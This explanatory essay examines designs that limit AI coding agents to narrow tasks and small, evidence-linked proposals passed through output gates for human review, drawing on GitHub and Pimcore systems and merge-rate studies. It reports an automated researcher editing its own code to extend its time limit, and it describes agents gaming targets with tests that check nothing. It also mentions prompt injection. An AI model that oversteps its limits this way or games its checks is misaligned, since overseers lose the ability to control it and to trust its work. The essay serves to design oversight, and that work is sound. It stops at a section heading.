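# Designs that limit AI agents to small, evidence-linked proposals for human review

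## What a reviewable proposal is and why human review runs short

An AI agent is a computer system that completes a task by taking many steps on its own, such as searching the web, running programs and editing files. Most current agents are built around a large language model connected to software tools, which let the model's output change things in the world. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it can achieve harder goals, work in more complex environments, adapt better to surprises and operate with less supervision. Agents are useful largely because they need little supervision, but this also makes it hard for a person to answer for what they do.

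One response is to let the agent work freely but restrict its output. The agent gets one narrow task and can deliver only a small proposal, which is a specific change or conclusion that takes effect only if a human reviewer accepts it. The reviewer can also reject the proposal or return it. Every proposal rests on claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false independently. The agent has to attach evidence to each claim and list what remains uncertain.

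The trace, the full record of what the agent did to produce its output, is not enough for review on its own. Shavit and colleagues warn that agents can produce thousands of words of reasoning for a single action, more than a user can follow, and that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down. A proposal therefore has to give the reviewer something to check without the trace, so that the reviewer needs the trace only when something looks wrong.

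### Acting, asking permission and proposing

When an agent acts by itself, a person learns of a mistake only after it has taken effect. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a real case in which the company Sakana AI was testing an automated researcher under a time limit. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Acting first is reasonable when the action is easy to undo, so Shavit and colleagues want actions that people review only afterwards to be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

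Requiring an agent to ask permission before each action lets a person decide before any harm is done. For this reason, OpenAI promised users of its agent product that they would always be in control, but Passi and Singh doubt it. If users have to review every action, the agent loses much of its practical value, and if they see too little of what it is doing, the approval prompt only looks like supervision. Small steps are another problem. Permission to open a file or run a search is nearly always harmless to grant, but a person who grants it thirty times still doesn't know whether the thirty steps add up to a right answer.

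An agent that makes proposals works on a private copy, where its steps affect no one, and an output gate (ordinary software that passes on only permitted kinds of output) can keep it there. The person decides once, on the finished result. This works only when the agent can prepare something without putting it into effect. For example, an agent can write a letter without sending it, but it cannot negotiate without involving the other party. Rejecting a proposal also wastes all the work behind it, whereas refusing a permission request would have stopped the agent earlier.

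A more serious worry is that a finished result hides too much from the reviewer. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, agents sometimes appeared to have completed a task until closer review revealed a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. The researchers conclude that overseers have to examine how an agent worked as well as what it delivered. This is a strong argument against giving reviewers only the result. A proposal can partly address this by including claims about method, such as that an analysis used every row of the data. But a reviewer who never opens the trace still depends on the agent, or on whoever designed the form, to have included the claims that matter.

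### The duplicated function

Suppose a company's billing program contains two functions (named pieces of code that other parts of the program can call) that both turn an amount of money into text for an invoice. A programmer who corrects one may not know about the other. Such duplicates may be becoming more common. *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, a guide from the software-hosting company GitHub, cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found more redundancy per change in agent-written code than in human-written code.

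Each weekday an agent looks for one such pair and proposes removing the copy. With invented names and figures, its proposal might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Delete the function `price_to_text`; make the two places that call it call `format_price` instead | The changed lines, before and after |
| Claim 1 | Both functions give the same results | The code of both, side by side; their outputs for 500 past invoice amounts, all matching |
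| Claim 2 | Nothing else uses the copy | A search of the whole program for `price_to_text`, which finds only its definition and the two calls |
| Claim 3 | The program's tests pass after the change | The log of the test run |
| Uncertain | Whether the two functions round alike for amounts with more than two decimal places | None of the 500 amounts had more than two |
| Not checked | Other programs in the company that might borrow the function | |

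On most software projects this would arrive as a pull request, a proposed change, shown line by line, that someone with authority over the project (a maintainer) can merge or close. The agent may have compared hundreds of functions and dropped a dozen candidates before it settled on this pair, but the proposal includes none of that. If the agent had asked permission at each step, the reviewer would have received a request for every search and test run, and would still have had to work out whether the functions match.

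### Why review becomes the bottleneck

A reviewer who has *T* minutes a day and needs *r* minutes per proposal can decide on at most *T*/*r* proposals a day. With two hours a day and fifteen minutes per proposal, the limit is eight. Once agents produce more than that, faster agents only lengthen the queue, unless the reviewer starts to skim. Small proposals with evidence attached are meant to reduce *r* without making the reviewer skim.

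Programmers who use agents heavily describe this ceiling from experience. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Julien Danjou writes of running seven sessions of the AI model Claude in parallel, each producing a pull request with tests. In theory the sessions can produce an enormous amount, but the practical output is limited to what one person can review and merge before the constant switching becomes too much. This is one person's experience, but broader figures are consistent with it. In *Agentic Code Review*, Addy Osmani cites GitHub figures showing that its Copilot assistant has done more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold rise in under a year, and that an agent is now involved in over a fifth of reviews on the platform. Osmani sums up the mismatch as four times the code for a tenth more value. He adds that most of the data behind the alarm come from large companies and overwhelmed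 open-source maintainers, so a small private project may feel much less of it.

Reviewers often work alone, and Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes this as ordinary practice. In the study it covers, maintainers accepted 81.2% of agent pull requests within the study period when there was one reviewer and 80.3% when there were several. These similar rates don't show that a second reviewer adds nothing, because single reviewers mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled repairs, and the data leave out faults found after acceptance.

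Review also has to take less time than doing the job by hand. Suppose a person needs *d* minutes to find and remove a duplicate by hand, takes *r* minutes to review each of the agent's proposals, and accepts a share *p* of them. Each proposal then saves *pd* minutes of manual work on average, so the agent saves time only if *r* < *pd*. If *p* is 0.8, about the merge rate in that study, and the chore takes forty minutes by hand, the break-even point is thirty-two minutes of review per proposal. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the agent and, more importantly, the harm from faulty proposals that the reviewer accepts.

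### When checking costs less than producing

The design therefore assumes that checking a result can take much less work than producing it. Bowers and Ludäscher, in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, make this difference one of the principles of their framework for trustworthy AI answers. They model it on the NP-complete problems of theoretical computer science, a large class for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but nobody knows a comparably quick way to find one.

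Factoring illustrates the gap. The number 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 is divisible by 193,707,721. Anyone can confirm this with one long division, but someone who looked for the factor by trying prime numbers in order would go through more than ten million of them first. The check works no matter how the factor was found, or whether the person or machine that found it is trustworthy.

The claim that a number has *no* factors is harder to check, because it covers every candidate and the obvious check repeats the whole search. For 474,397,531, that means trying divisors up to about 21,781. Bowers and Ludäscher had a language model produce a Pratt certificate, which replaces thousands of trial divisions with a few hundred multiplications. The certificate consists of the prime factors of the number one below (2, 3, 5 and 251) and a "witness", 46,305,020. The checker raises the witness to the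 power 474,397,530, divides by 474,397,531 and confirms that the remainder is 1. It then repeats the calculation with the exponent divided by each of the four primes in turn, and confirms that none of the remainders is 1. This shows that the powers of the witness run through 474,397,530 different remainders before repeating, which can happen only if 474,397,531 is prime.

Here a theorem links the absence of factors to something one can show. Most claims that a search missed nothing have no such theorem to support them. An agent that reports no contrary studies can list where it looked, and a reviewer can check that list, but the reviewer has to search again to establish that it is complete.

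The claims about the duplicated function differ in this way. Anyone can rerun the tests. The search for other uses of the copy is easy to repeat and finds every direct mention in the program, but it misses calls whose names the program assembles while running, and it doesn't cover programs stored elsewhere. A single amount on which the two functions differ would refute the claim that they give the same results, while 500 matches establish it only for those 500 amounts. Extending the claim to other amounts takes an argument from the code itself. The choice of task matters too. Removing one duplicate requires no claim about how many others remain, but an agent asked to find *all* duplicates would have to claim that none remain, which is hard to check.

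### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a capable system should recommend and a person should decide predates language-model agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky distinguished "tool" from "agent" AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, an assessment of an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Both kinds calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including likely consequences and other options that did well. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes, displays the best one and leaves the user free to ignore it. Karnofsky's tool takes its data as fixed, or gathers more only by a few safe, predetermined means, so an agent that searches, runs code and edits files before it reports is a tool in his sense only when it delivers its result.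 The best-known reply is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Its argument, as *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* summarises it, is that systems confined to computation in support of humans will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that act. The spread of coding agents supports Gwern's economic argument. The small-proposal design accommodates it by letting the system act while it works and leaving only the last step to a person.

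The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes a different approach in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. His agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the rating is hypothetical, one person can oversee many agents, and the overseer's imagined deliberation over each decision can last far longer than a working day, though Christiano would have the agent sometimes consult the real overseer when stakes are high. This avoids the limit on reviewers' time that proposal designs face, but the agent can act on a wrong prediction of approval without anyone checking. Christiano also raises a problem that actual review does not remove. An overseer may rate an action highly because they don't understand it, and an agent that maximises approval might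 find such actions.

The emphasis on narrow tasks has a precedent in Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which pictured advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation, that deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler saw little reason for people to cede strategic decisions to AI, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. In a retrospective, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he thought this picture fitted language-model systems quite well. *The Open Agency Model*, which he wrote a few months before the retrospective, has some models generate varied plans, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within budgets and deadlines. He remarks there that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, a rule that suits any reviewer.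 But the humans in his model choose among plans that other systems have already compared and criticised, whereas the reviewer of the duplicated function gets one proposal, possibly from a single agent, and has to criticise it themselves.

In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought, a research organisation that built AI tools for reasoning, argues for supervising how a system works rather than scoring its results. A system asked whether iron supplements help, for example, would clarify the question, search for studies, test each for relevance, design and risk of bias, discard those that fail and summarise the rest, and people could judge every step. Ought argues that for many important questions the outcome arrives decades late or never, and that a system that developers optimise on outcome scores will eventually have an incentive to game them. It also admits that training a system end to end on a score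 has usually produced better results on that score. The small-proposal design also gives people separate pieces to judge, but it divides up only the justification, not the work itself. The agent may find the duplicated function by any method, provided that the three claims hold up.

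## Giving the agent one narrow task and a fixed form of output

A team can instruct an agent to "propose one duplicate a day and nothing else", but instructions alone don't guarantee that it will comply. The model may misread them or follow other instructions hidden in a bug report or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. An output gate is more dependable because it applies the same rules whatever the agent has read.

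GitHub Agentic Workflows is built around such a gate. A team describes a recurring chore in plain language, and a compiler turns the description into an automated job with fixed permissions and outputs. The system has been in public preview since June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Under the hood* says the engineers assume an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse its legitimate channels.

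### From request to pull request

The agent that looks for duplicated functions would run in an isolated container, where it can read the project, edit a private copy and run programs. It has no credentials for changing anything on GitHub. After removing the duplicate in its copy, it calls the `create_pull_request` tool with a title and a description. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (working draft, 1 October 2026), this call only records a request. A small program checks that the request has the right fields and adds it as one line to a file. If a field is missing or too long, the agent immediately gets an error message and can correct the request.

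When the agent has finished, a separate job picks up the file. This job has permission to write to the project, and the agent cannot reach it. It checks the form of each request again and counts the requests of each type against the limits. It then removes dangerous content, such as scripts, from the text and, if the team keeps a list of allowed websites, blanks out links to any others. It also confirms that the request concerns a permitted project and that everything it refers to exists. The job contacts GitHub's servers about a request only after the request has passed every check.

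The team also declares which types of request the agent may make. In GitHub's *Example* of automated repository maintenance, the software would block the agent from closing an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks) if the team had not declared that type of request.

For a permitted pull request, the job copies the agent's changes onto a new branch (a parallel version of the project) and opens the pull request from there. By default, a footer links to the record of the run so reviewers can check it. A maintainer then merges or closes the pull request.

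The code may have changed while the agent was working. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the job tries to apply the agent's edits to the latest version, and if they clash with someone else's, the pull request shows the conflict for a person to resolve. This catches competing edits to the same lines but can miss a change elsewhere that makes the agent's evidence out of date. Suppose a colleague adds a third call to `price_to_text` in another file after the agent has searched for uses of it. The changes merge without conflict, but the claim that nothing else uses the copy is now false. The project's tests might reveal the broken call, but pull requests from these agents don't trigger automatic tests unless the team configures them to. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* explains that the general rule prevents automated jobs from triggering one another in endless loops. A reviewer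 who wants current evidence therefore has to rerun the search and the tests, or have the team automate both.

A pull request waits for a person, but a new issue or comment appears as soon as the job has processed it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* warns that calls to these tools "are not previews". Teams can also let an agent merge pull requests that meet set conditions, although the system always blocks merges into a project's default branch, which is normally its main version. For more control, teams can turn on a preview mode or require a person's approval before particular actions. The gate guarantees only that an agent stays within the outputs its team has declared, so whether a human reviews them depends on which outputs the team chose.

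### What the limits stop

Most of the defaults are strict about the number of outputs and generous about their size:

| Limit | Default |
|---|---|
| New issues per run | 1 |
| New pull requests per run | 1 |
| Comments per run | 1 |
| Files changed per pull request | 100 |
| Size of the change | 1,024 KB |
| Running time of the agent | 20 minutes |
| Status of a new pull request | Draft, which the agent cannot override |

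If an agent makes more requests of one type than its limit allows, the job refuses all of them, including those within the limit. An agent that makes fifty requests where the team expected one has probably gone wrong, and the first of the fifty is no more trustworthy than the rest. For example, GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) for 27 April lists a fix for jsweep, one of the company's own agents, which had been calling `create_pull_request` in a loop.

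These limits apply to each run separately. An agent that runs once a day can open one pull request a day, while one that runs whenever a user reports a bug can open one for every report. Teams can also set unmerged pull requests to close automatically after a fixed period, such as the 14 days used as an example in GitHub's documentation. This keeps old proposals from piling up, but a pull request may close before anyone has read it.

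A hundred files is far too many for a small proposal, and the description can run to 65,536 characters, or roughly ten thousand words. These defaults guard against a runaway agent, so a team that wants small proposals has to set tighter limits. For the duplicated function, a cap of three files would be enough, one for the definition and up to two for the calls. Teams can also list the files that an agent may change. Even without such a list, the gate by default rejects changes to certain protected files, including lists of the outside software a project depends on, agents' instruction files and the folder that holds the automated jobs. It would therefore reject the change if an agent tried to lengthen its own time limit by editing its job description, much as Sakana AI's automated researcher tried to do by editing its code.

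The form also gives the agent ways to report that it has no proposal. An output called `noop` records that the agent finished and found nothing to do. Two others report missing data or a missing tool, and `report_incomplete` signals that a failure, such as a crashed server, kept the task from running properly. GitHub's system treats this last signal as a failure even if the agent's program ended normally. Without these signals, silence from the duplicate finder could mean either that the code has no duplicates or that the search tool is broken. The agent also has one less reason to submit a bad proposal, because it can complete its run without one. An empty answer is a crude way to state uncertainty, but software can recognise it without interpreting text.

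None of these checks establishes that a proposal is right. GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce content that looks legitimate but doesn't suit the context, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. A team can add some protection by having the agent attach structured data with defined fields, such as a claim, a link to the evidence and a list of what the agent did not check. The gate can then reject data with a missing field and check that the evidence link points to a permitted site, but it can't establish that the page supports the claim.

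### The same idea for database edits

Pimcore, a platform for managing product data, documents and media files, uses a similar review step for database changes. Its *HITL Proposals* (short for "human in the loop") describes a system in which an agent calls a tool to propose a change to a product record. The software tests the edit without changing the record, stores the tested version and returns only an identification number to the model. The user then sees the current and proposed values side by side and can approve the edit, reject it or ask for a revision.

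Pimcore keeps the stored version away from the model because language models can drop or invent fields when they copy complex data. The user therefore approves exactly what the software tested. When the user approves, the software checks again that they have permission and compares the record's modification date with the stored one so that it doesn't overwrite a colleague's newer edit.

Pimcore allows larger proposals. An agent can propose up to twenty new records as one set, which the user reviews one by one but approves together. For some other edits, the user can tick several rows and approve them with one click. The agent may add a summary as a caption, but the form does not require a reason for each change. If the agent proposes a price correction, for example, a reviewer can see that 19.90 would become 18.90 but may have to look elsewhere to find out which price is right.

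As with GitHub's system, teams using Pimcore decide whether to require review. Pimcore also offers tools that write directly to the database, but recommends them only for tightly scoped automation. An agent without those tools cannot skip the proposal step.

### How a narrow task shortens review

To judge an ordinary pull request, reviewers have to work out what it is for, which parts of the program it affects and what could go wrong. When an agent has one narrow, recurring task, they know most of this before they open a proposal. For every proposal from the duplicate finder, they check whether one function can replace another without changing what the program does.

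Because the question stays the same, the reviewer can reuse a checklist. For duplicate functions, it might include checking whether the two agree on negative amounts, zero and unusual currencies, whether anything else calls the copy, and whether someone had a reason to keep the two apart. The last item is easy to forget. Two functions may match only by coincidence, for instance because invoices and tax forms currently follow the same rounding rule, and merging the functions would cause trouble when one rule changes. After running into this once, a reviewer can add the item to the checklist for every later proposal, and perhaps to the form the agent fills in.

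A known task also makes unrelated changes easier to spot. If a proposal to remove a duplicate also changes how the program calculates tax, the reviewer can return it without deciding whether the new calculation is correct. In a pull request titled "improve billing code", the same change might look like part of the job. The gate can catch some of these cases by checking the list of permitted files, but the reviewer must catch unrelated edits inside a permitted file.

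Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example spends five of the fifteen minutes working out what a proposal is for. If a familiar task removes those five minutes, a reviewer with two hours a day can decide on twelve proposals instead of eight. The five minutes are an assumption, and someone who has approved forty similar proposals may look less closely at the next one.

GitHub similarly limits jsweep, the agent with the loop fault, to tidying one JavaScript file per day. GitHub says this limit turns a chore that teams always postpone into steady work without "code review fatigue", but it is describing its own agent and gives no measurement of review time.

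When each agent has a narrow task, a team needs many agents to cover much ground. Limiting each agent to one proposal per run doesn't limit the total number of proposals. If thirty agents each open one pull request a day, a reviewer who can handle twelve ends the day eighteen behind. Switching between thirty kinds of question also takes up some of the time the reviewer saves by being familiar with each kind.

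### Peli's Agent Factory

GitHub Next, Microsoft Research and collaborators tried this with more than a hundred automated workflows, described in GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory*. They ran the workflows mostly on the project that develops GitHub Agentic Workflows. Some workflows only analysed the project, while others proposed changes. The team concluded that they had found more useful applications with specialised agents than they would have with a single general coding agent, and that strict constraints made experiments easier.

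GitHub's series *Meet the Workflows* (2026) gives merge rates for individual agents. The agents below include tightly restricted ones and two with much broader assignments.

| Agent | Task and restrictions | Pull requests merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Code Detector | Recently changed code only; repeats of more than 10 lines or in at least 3 places; at most 3 issues per run | 76 of 96 | 79.2% |
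| Large File Simplifier | The largest file only; weekdays; at most 1 issue, and none while an earlier one is open | 26 of 33 | 78.8% |
| Semantic Function Refactor | Functions that seem to be in the wrong file; closes its earlier issues before opening new ones | 112 of 142 | 78.9% |
| Go Module Usage Expert | Reviews how the project uses outside code libraries | 58 of 74 | 78.4% |
| Plan Command | Splits any issue into smaller tasks when a developer asks | 514 of 761 | 67.5% |
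| Discussion Task Miner | Looks for possible tasks in discussion threads | 60 of 105 | 57.1% |

The Large File Simplifier can have at most one issue open at a time, however often it runs, so it makes new proposals only as fast as the team handles them. A limit per run would not do this, because unanswered proposals would accumulate from one run to the next.

The first three agents in the table had 214 of 271 pull requests merged (79%), against 574 of 866 (66%) for the two broad ones. Nobody assigned tasks to agents at random, so the difference could come entirely from the tasks rather than from the agents' narrow scope. The Duplicate Code Detector picks its own cases and can skip doubtful ones, while the Plan Command has to work on whatever issue a developer brings, and developers may ask for a plan when an issue is complicated. The 79% is also slightly lower than the roughly 81% in the study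 that Help Net Security covered, though that study looked at other projects and other kinds of work.

The figures also describe chains of agents more than single ones. The Duplicate Code Detector and the Large File Simplifier file issues rather than pull requests, and GitHub explains that other agents turn the Simplifier's issues into code. The Go Module Usage Expert is even further from the final change. In GitHub's example, it opened a discussion about a library that had just been updated, and a team member asked a planning agent to find tasks in the discussion. The planning agent created five sub-tasks, which further runs solved. The first agent in such a chain gets credit for a merge even though the merge depends on how well later agents wrote the code. A pull request from this chain might also count towards the planning agent's total, in which case the rows of the table overlap.

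The rates don't cover what happens before a pull request exists. The Large File Simplifier created 37 issues, which led to 33 pull requests and 26 merges. If each issue led to at most one merged change, about 70% of its suggestions ended in one. The Semantic Function Refactor's 99 issues led to 142 pull requests, so some issues must have produced more than one. The same rate can therefore reflect quite different amounts of work per suggestion.

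The team was also judging its own agents, in its own project, while developing a product that the agents served to demonstrate. It knew the code better than outsiders would, but it had reasons to be generous, and another team might have rejected more of the pull requests. A merge shows only that someone accepted a change, so the merge rate also counts any changes with faults that nobody noticed.

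The most telling remark in the series for human review is GitHub's aside that "no one can read all these outputs" except another workflow. The team calls its experiment extreme and expects most projects to need far fewer agents. The trial makes it plausible that narrow agents can produce many changes that a willing team accepts, but it does not show how long the team spent on each decision or how many mistakes got through.

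### Meeting the target without serving its purpose

A narrow task needs a definite target, and an agent may reach it in a way that defeats the target's purpose. Suppose a team wants better tests and asks an agent to raise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. The agent can do this by writing tests that call functions without checking the results. Such a test could run every line of `format_price` and still pass if the function put the decimal point in the wrong place. The proposal would be small, within scope, and backed by an accurate report that coverage rose from 70% to 72%.

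Other targets have the same weakness. One pull request that began with the Semantic Function Refactor reduced a file from 928 lines to 133 by splitting it into modules. The code will be easier to work with if each module has a clear purpose, but splitting the file at arbitrary points would have reduced the line count just as much. GitHub's engineers warn in *Under the hood* that agents pursue their tasks "by any means". They are writing about attempts to get around security restrictions, but an agent might also look for an easy way to raise a coverage figure.

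The target only determines what the agent proposes. A person still makes the final decision and can reject a test that lacks a comparison. This works when the defect is visible in the proposal and the reviewer is looking for it. It works less well when the form puts a coverage figure first, because coverage is not what the reviewer should be judging.

A better remedy is for the form to state the purpose as a claim that can be proved false. For a new test, the claim could be that the test fails when the function is wrong. The agent would deliberately introduce a mistake into `format_price`, run the test and attach the log showing the failure. A test that checks nothing cannot produce this log. Software can make such checks before a person sees the proposal, much as Meta filters the tests its own tool writes. Meeting this requirement still doesn't guarantee a useful test, since an agent could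 choose mistakes that are easy to catch and unlike any that programmers make, but it is much harder to do with a worthless test.

A log can't show whether some purposes have been met. Whether a divided file is easier to understand, for example, depends on the people who will work with it. For these tasks, the team can let the agent suggest where to divide the file and leave the decision to someone who knows the code. The team can also choose tasks whose target is nearly the same as their purpose, such as removing true duplicates, which is useful in itself. Raising the test coverage percentage is useful only if the tests are good.

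Broad tasks also leave room for shortcuts. An agent told to "improve the tests" has to decide what counts as improvement, and may choose coverage without telling anyone. With an explicit target, the team at least knows which shortcut to look for. That helps in reviewing a single proposal, but over months a narrow agent can repeat the same shortcut every day, in changes that each look harmless.

A team can make this worse by using merge rates to decide which agents to keep. It will then keep agents whose proposals are easy to accept, whether or not they benefit the project. Reviewers who see one proposal at a time will have trouble noticing. To find out, someone would have to compare all the tests an agent added over several months with the bugs users reported in that time, and count how many of those bugs the tests had caught.

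## Keeping each proposal small

A narrow task can still lead to a large proposal. If sixty places in the billing program called `price_to_text`, an agent that removed the function would have to edit all sixty. Agents also tend to write a lot of code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that commits, the saved steps in which programmers build up a project, tend to add more lines, in more files, when an agent helps write them than when people write them alone. DX, a company that measures programmers' productivity, reported in its newsletter *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request at one group of companies grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026.

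Proposals can stay small even as a project's throughput rises. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) followed two open-source projects for running language models. In one of them, vLLM, the median merged pull request added 18 lines in the earliest period and 19 in the latest, while throughput rose 21-fold.

### What counts as small

Lines changed and files touched are the easiest measures, and an output gate can cap either, as GitHub's does. They indicate how much a reviewer has to read. The number of claims is a better guide to how much there is to check, and the number of separate decisions to how much there is to judge. Two changes are separate decisions if a sensible reviewer could accept one and reject the other. The measures can disagree widely, as in these invented proposals:

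| Proposal | Lines | Files | Claims | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `price_to_text` and redirect its two calls | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Rename a function everywhere | 600 | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Keep users logged in for 30 days instead of one hour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "Tidy the billing code" | 120 | 4 | 11 | 5 |

Ordinary software can do the renaming and confirm that no old name remains, so the 600 renamed lines may take less time to review than the 14-line change. The tidying will probably take longest to review, and a reviewer who dislikes one of its five decisions has to return all five or separate them. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* that a large routine change may need little discussion, while a small one can take longer if it raises questions about design, testing or correctness.

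The size of a change doesn't determine how much damage it could do. The login change is tiny by every measure, yet it could let someone with a stolen laptop use the account for a month. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers at Rootly, which makes software for handling outages, no longer treat the size of a change as a useful signal. They look instead at its "blast radius", meaning how much could break.

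For a reviewer, the best limit would be one decision per proposal. Ordinary software can't count decisions, so teams limit lines of code instead. An agent close to that limit can save space by leaving out tests, but a team can avoid this by not counting test files. Limits on lines or files also don't apply to work such as checking whether a supplier still holds a safety certificate. Such work can be limited by claims or decisions instead, but the measurements below all come from software development.

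### Why effort can grow faster than length

A reviewer has to check each part of a change and whether the parts work together. A change with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so going from five parts to twenty raises the number of pairs from 10 to 190. Having to check every pair is close to a worst case, since most pairs in real code don't affect each other, and in a renaming almost none do.

Dividing the twenty parts into four proposals of five leaves 40 pairs of parts within proposals and 150 pairs split between them. This saves the reviewer a great deal of work if the 150 split pairs rarely matter, but if they do matter, the reviewer still needs to check them and no single proposal shows both parts.

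Research on human code review has long favoured small changes. In 2006 SmartBear, which sells a code-review tool, published a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco Systems. Reviewers found fewer defects per line in longer changes, so SmartBear recommended reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The reviewers may have tired, or the longer changes may have contained fewer defects per line to begin with. Google's public advice to programmers is that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 is usually too large. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that the share of useful review comments at Microsoft fell as a change touched more files. The essay *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* predicts that pull requests will grow as agents take on larger tasks, and that reviewers will overlook more defects as a result.

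### Size and merging in agents' pull requests

Most research on agents' pull requests uses one dataset, described in *AIDev* (2026). It holds 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Many researchers use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed this subset, of which maintainers had merged 71%. The unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, but the difference was small. The paper measured it with Cliff's delta, which compares every merged pull request with every unmerged one and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference. Cliff's delta was −0.17 for lines changed and −0.10 for files. Ignoring ties, −0.17 means that the unmerged pull request changes more lines in about 58 or 59 of every 100 random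 pairs of one merged and one unmerged pull request. The difference was larger for failed automatic checks, at −0.24.

In their regression, the link with length was even weaker. A thousand extra lines lowered the odds of merging by about 0.3%, while each failed check lowered them by about 15%. The paper's text gives the effect of length as roughly 1% per line, but this appears to come from rounding. Using raw line counts probably hides some of the effect, because a few enormous pull requests make the difference between 20 and 200 lines negligible by comparison.

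Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, dealt with this by taking the logarithm of the number of lines, so that each doubling counts about equally. They used the same subset and compared pull requests that maintainers had merged with those they had closed. Larger changes merged less often, even after the model controlled for which agent wrote them, whether anyone reviewed them and how soon. If long changes put people off starting a review, controlling for review may have removed part of the effect of length. Destefanis and colleagues reached a similar result in *The Dose Makes the Agent* (2026). According to Farrag's summary, they found that larger changes were less likely to merge for every agent. These three studies agree on the direction, but they all draw on AIDev, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

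Other evidence suggests that size matters less. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by agents, acceptance varied more with the repository's history than with any measured property of the fix. Repositories that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Greptile (2026), a company that sells automated code review, measured the share of files in a pull request that someone edited again within a week. For people's pull requests, the share was 9.9% when they touched one file and 9.8% when they touched more than ten. For Devin's, it fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. Re-editing is only a rough sign of faults, and an equal share of more files still means more files to fix. In the same data, the average number of review rounds before merging rose from 1.27 for the shortest pull requests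 to 2.38 for the longest.

Merging is a doubtful measure of quality. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being replaced by a newer change, and 33.1% showed no reason. Of the 364 merged pull requests they read, 79.1% had no visible feedback or correction. Of the 562 rejections that Ehsani and colleagues classified, 228 had received no meaningful human attention. One maintainer did object directly to size: "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

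### Easy tasks and small changes

Easy tasks tend to need small changes, and maintainers accept easy work more readily, so size could predict rejection without causing it. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, 84% of documentation changes merged but only 55% of performance improvements did. A hypothetical sample could contain 1,000 of each, with 800 of the documentation changes and 200 of the performance changes being short. If each type merged at its observed rate regardless of length, 782 of the 1,000 short changes would merge, compared with 608 of the 1,000 long ones. The merge rate would be 17 percentage points higher for short changes, even though shortening a change would not make it more likely to merge.

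The regressions in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* don't include the type of task, so neither rules this out. The choice of agent can also distort the comparison. Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests, and maintainers merged 83% of Codex's, against 51% for the other four agents combined. In *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), which examined 71,677 pull requests, a gap associated with co-authorship changed from −21.8 to +23.7 percentage points when the analysis left out Codex. Nachuma and Zibran controlled for the agent, and Destefanis and colleagues found the link with size for each agent separately, so differences between agents don't explain away their results.

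The effects of repositories are harder to separate from those of agents, because only 62 of the 958 repositories in the sample that *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) assessed had pull requests from more than one agent. Length can also be a result of review, because a pull request grows when a reviewer asks for more tests.

An experiment could settle the matter by dividing the same work in different ways. Researchers would collect a few hundred tasks that an agent could deliver either whole or in parts, have the agent complete each one, and randomly assign reviewers to receive the result as one proposal or as a series. Both versions would contain the same final code, so they would be equally difficult. The researchers would hide known faults in some of the work, including faults that appear only when two parts combine, and measure the total review time per task and the share of faults that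 reviewers accepted.

They would also have to count finished tasks rather than merged proposals. Suppose maintainers accept 60% of tasks delivered whole and 90% of the parts when tasks are split. If a task has five parts, each accepted or rejected independently, the chance that all five are accepted is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Splitting would raise the merge rate per proposal by half but leave the share of finished tasks about the same.

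### Dividing large work

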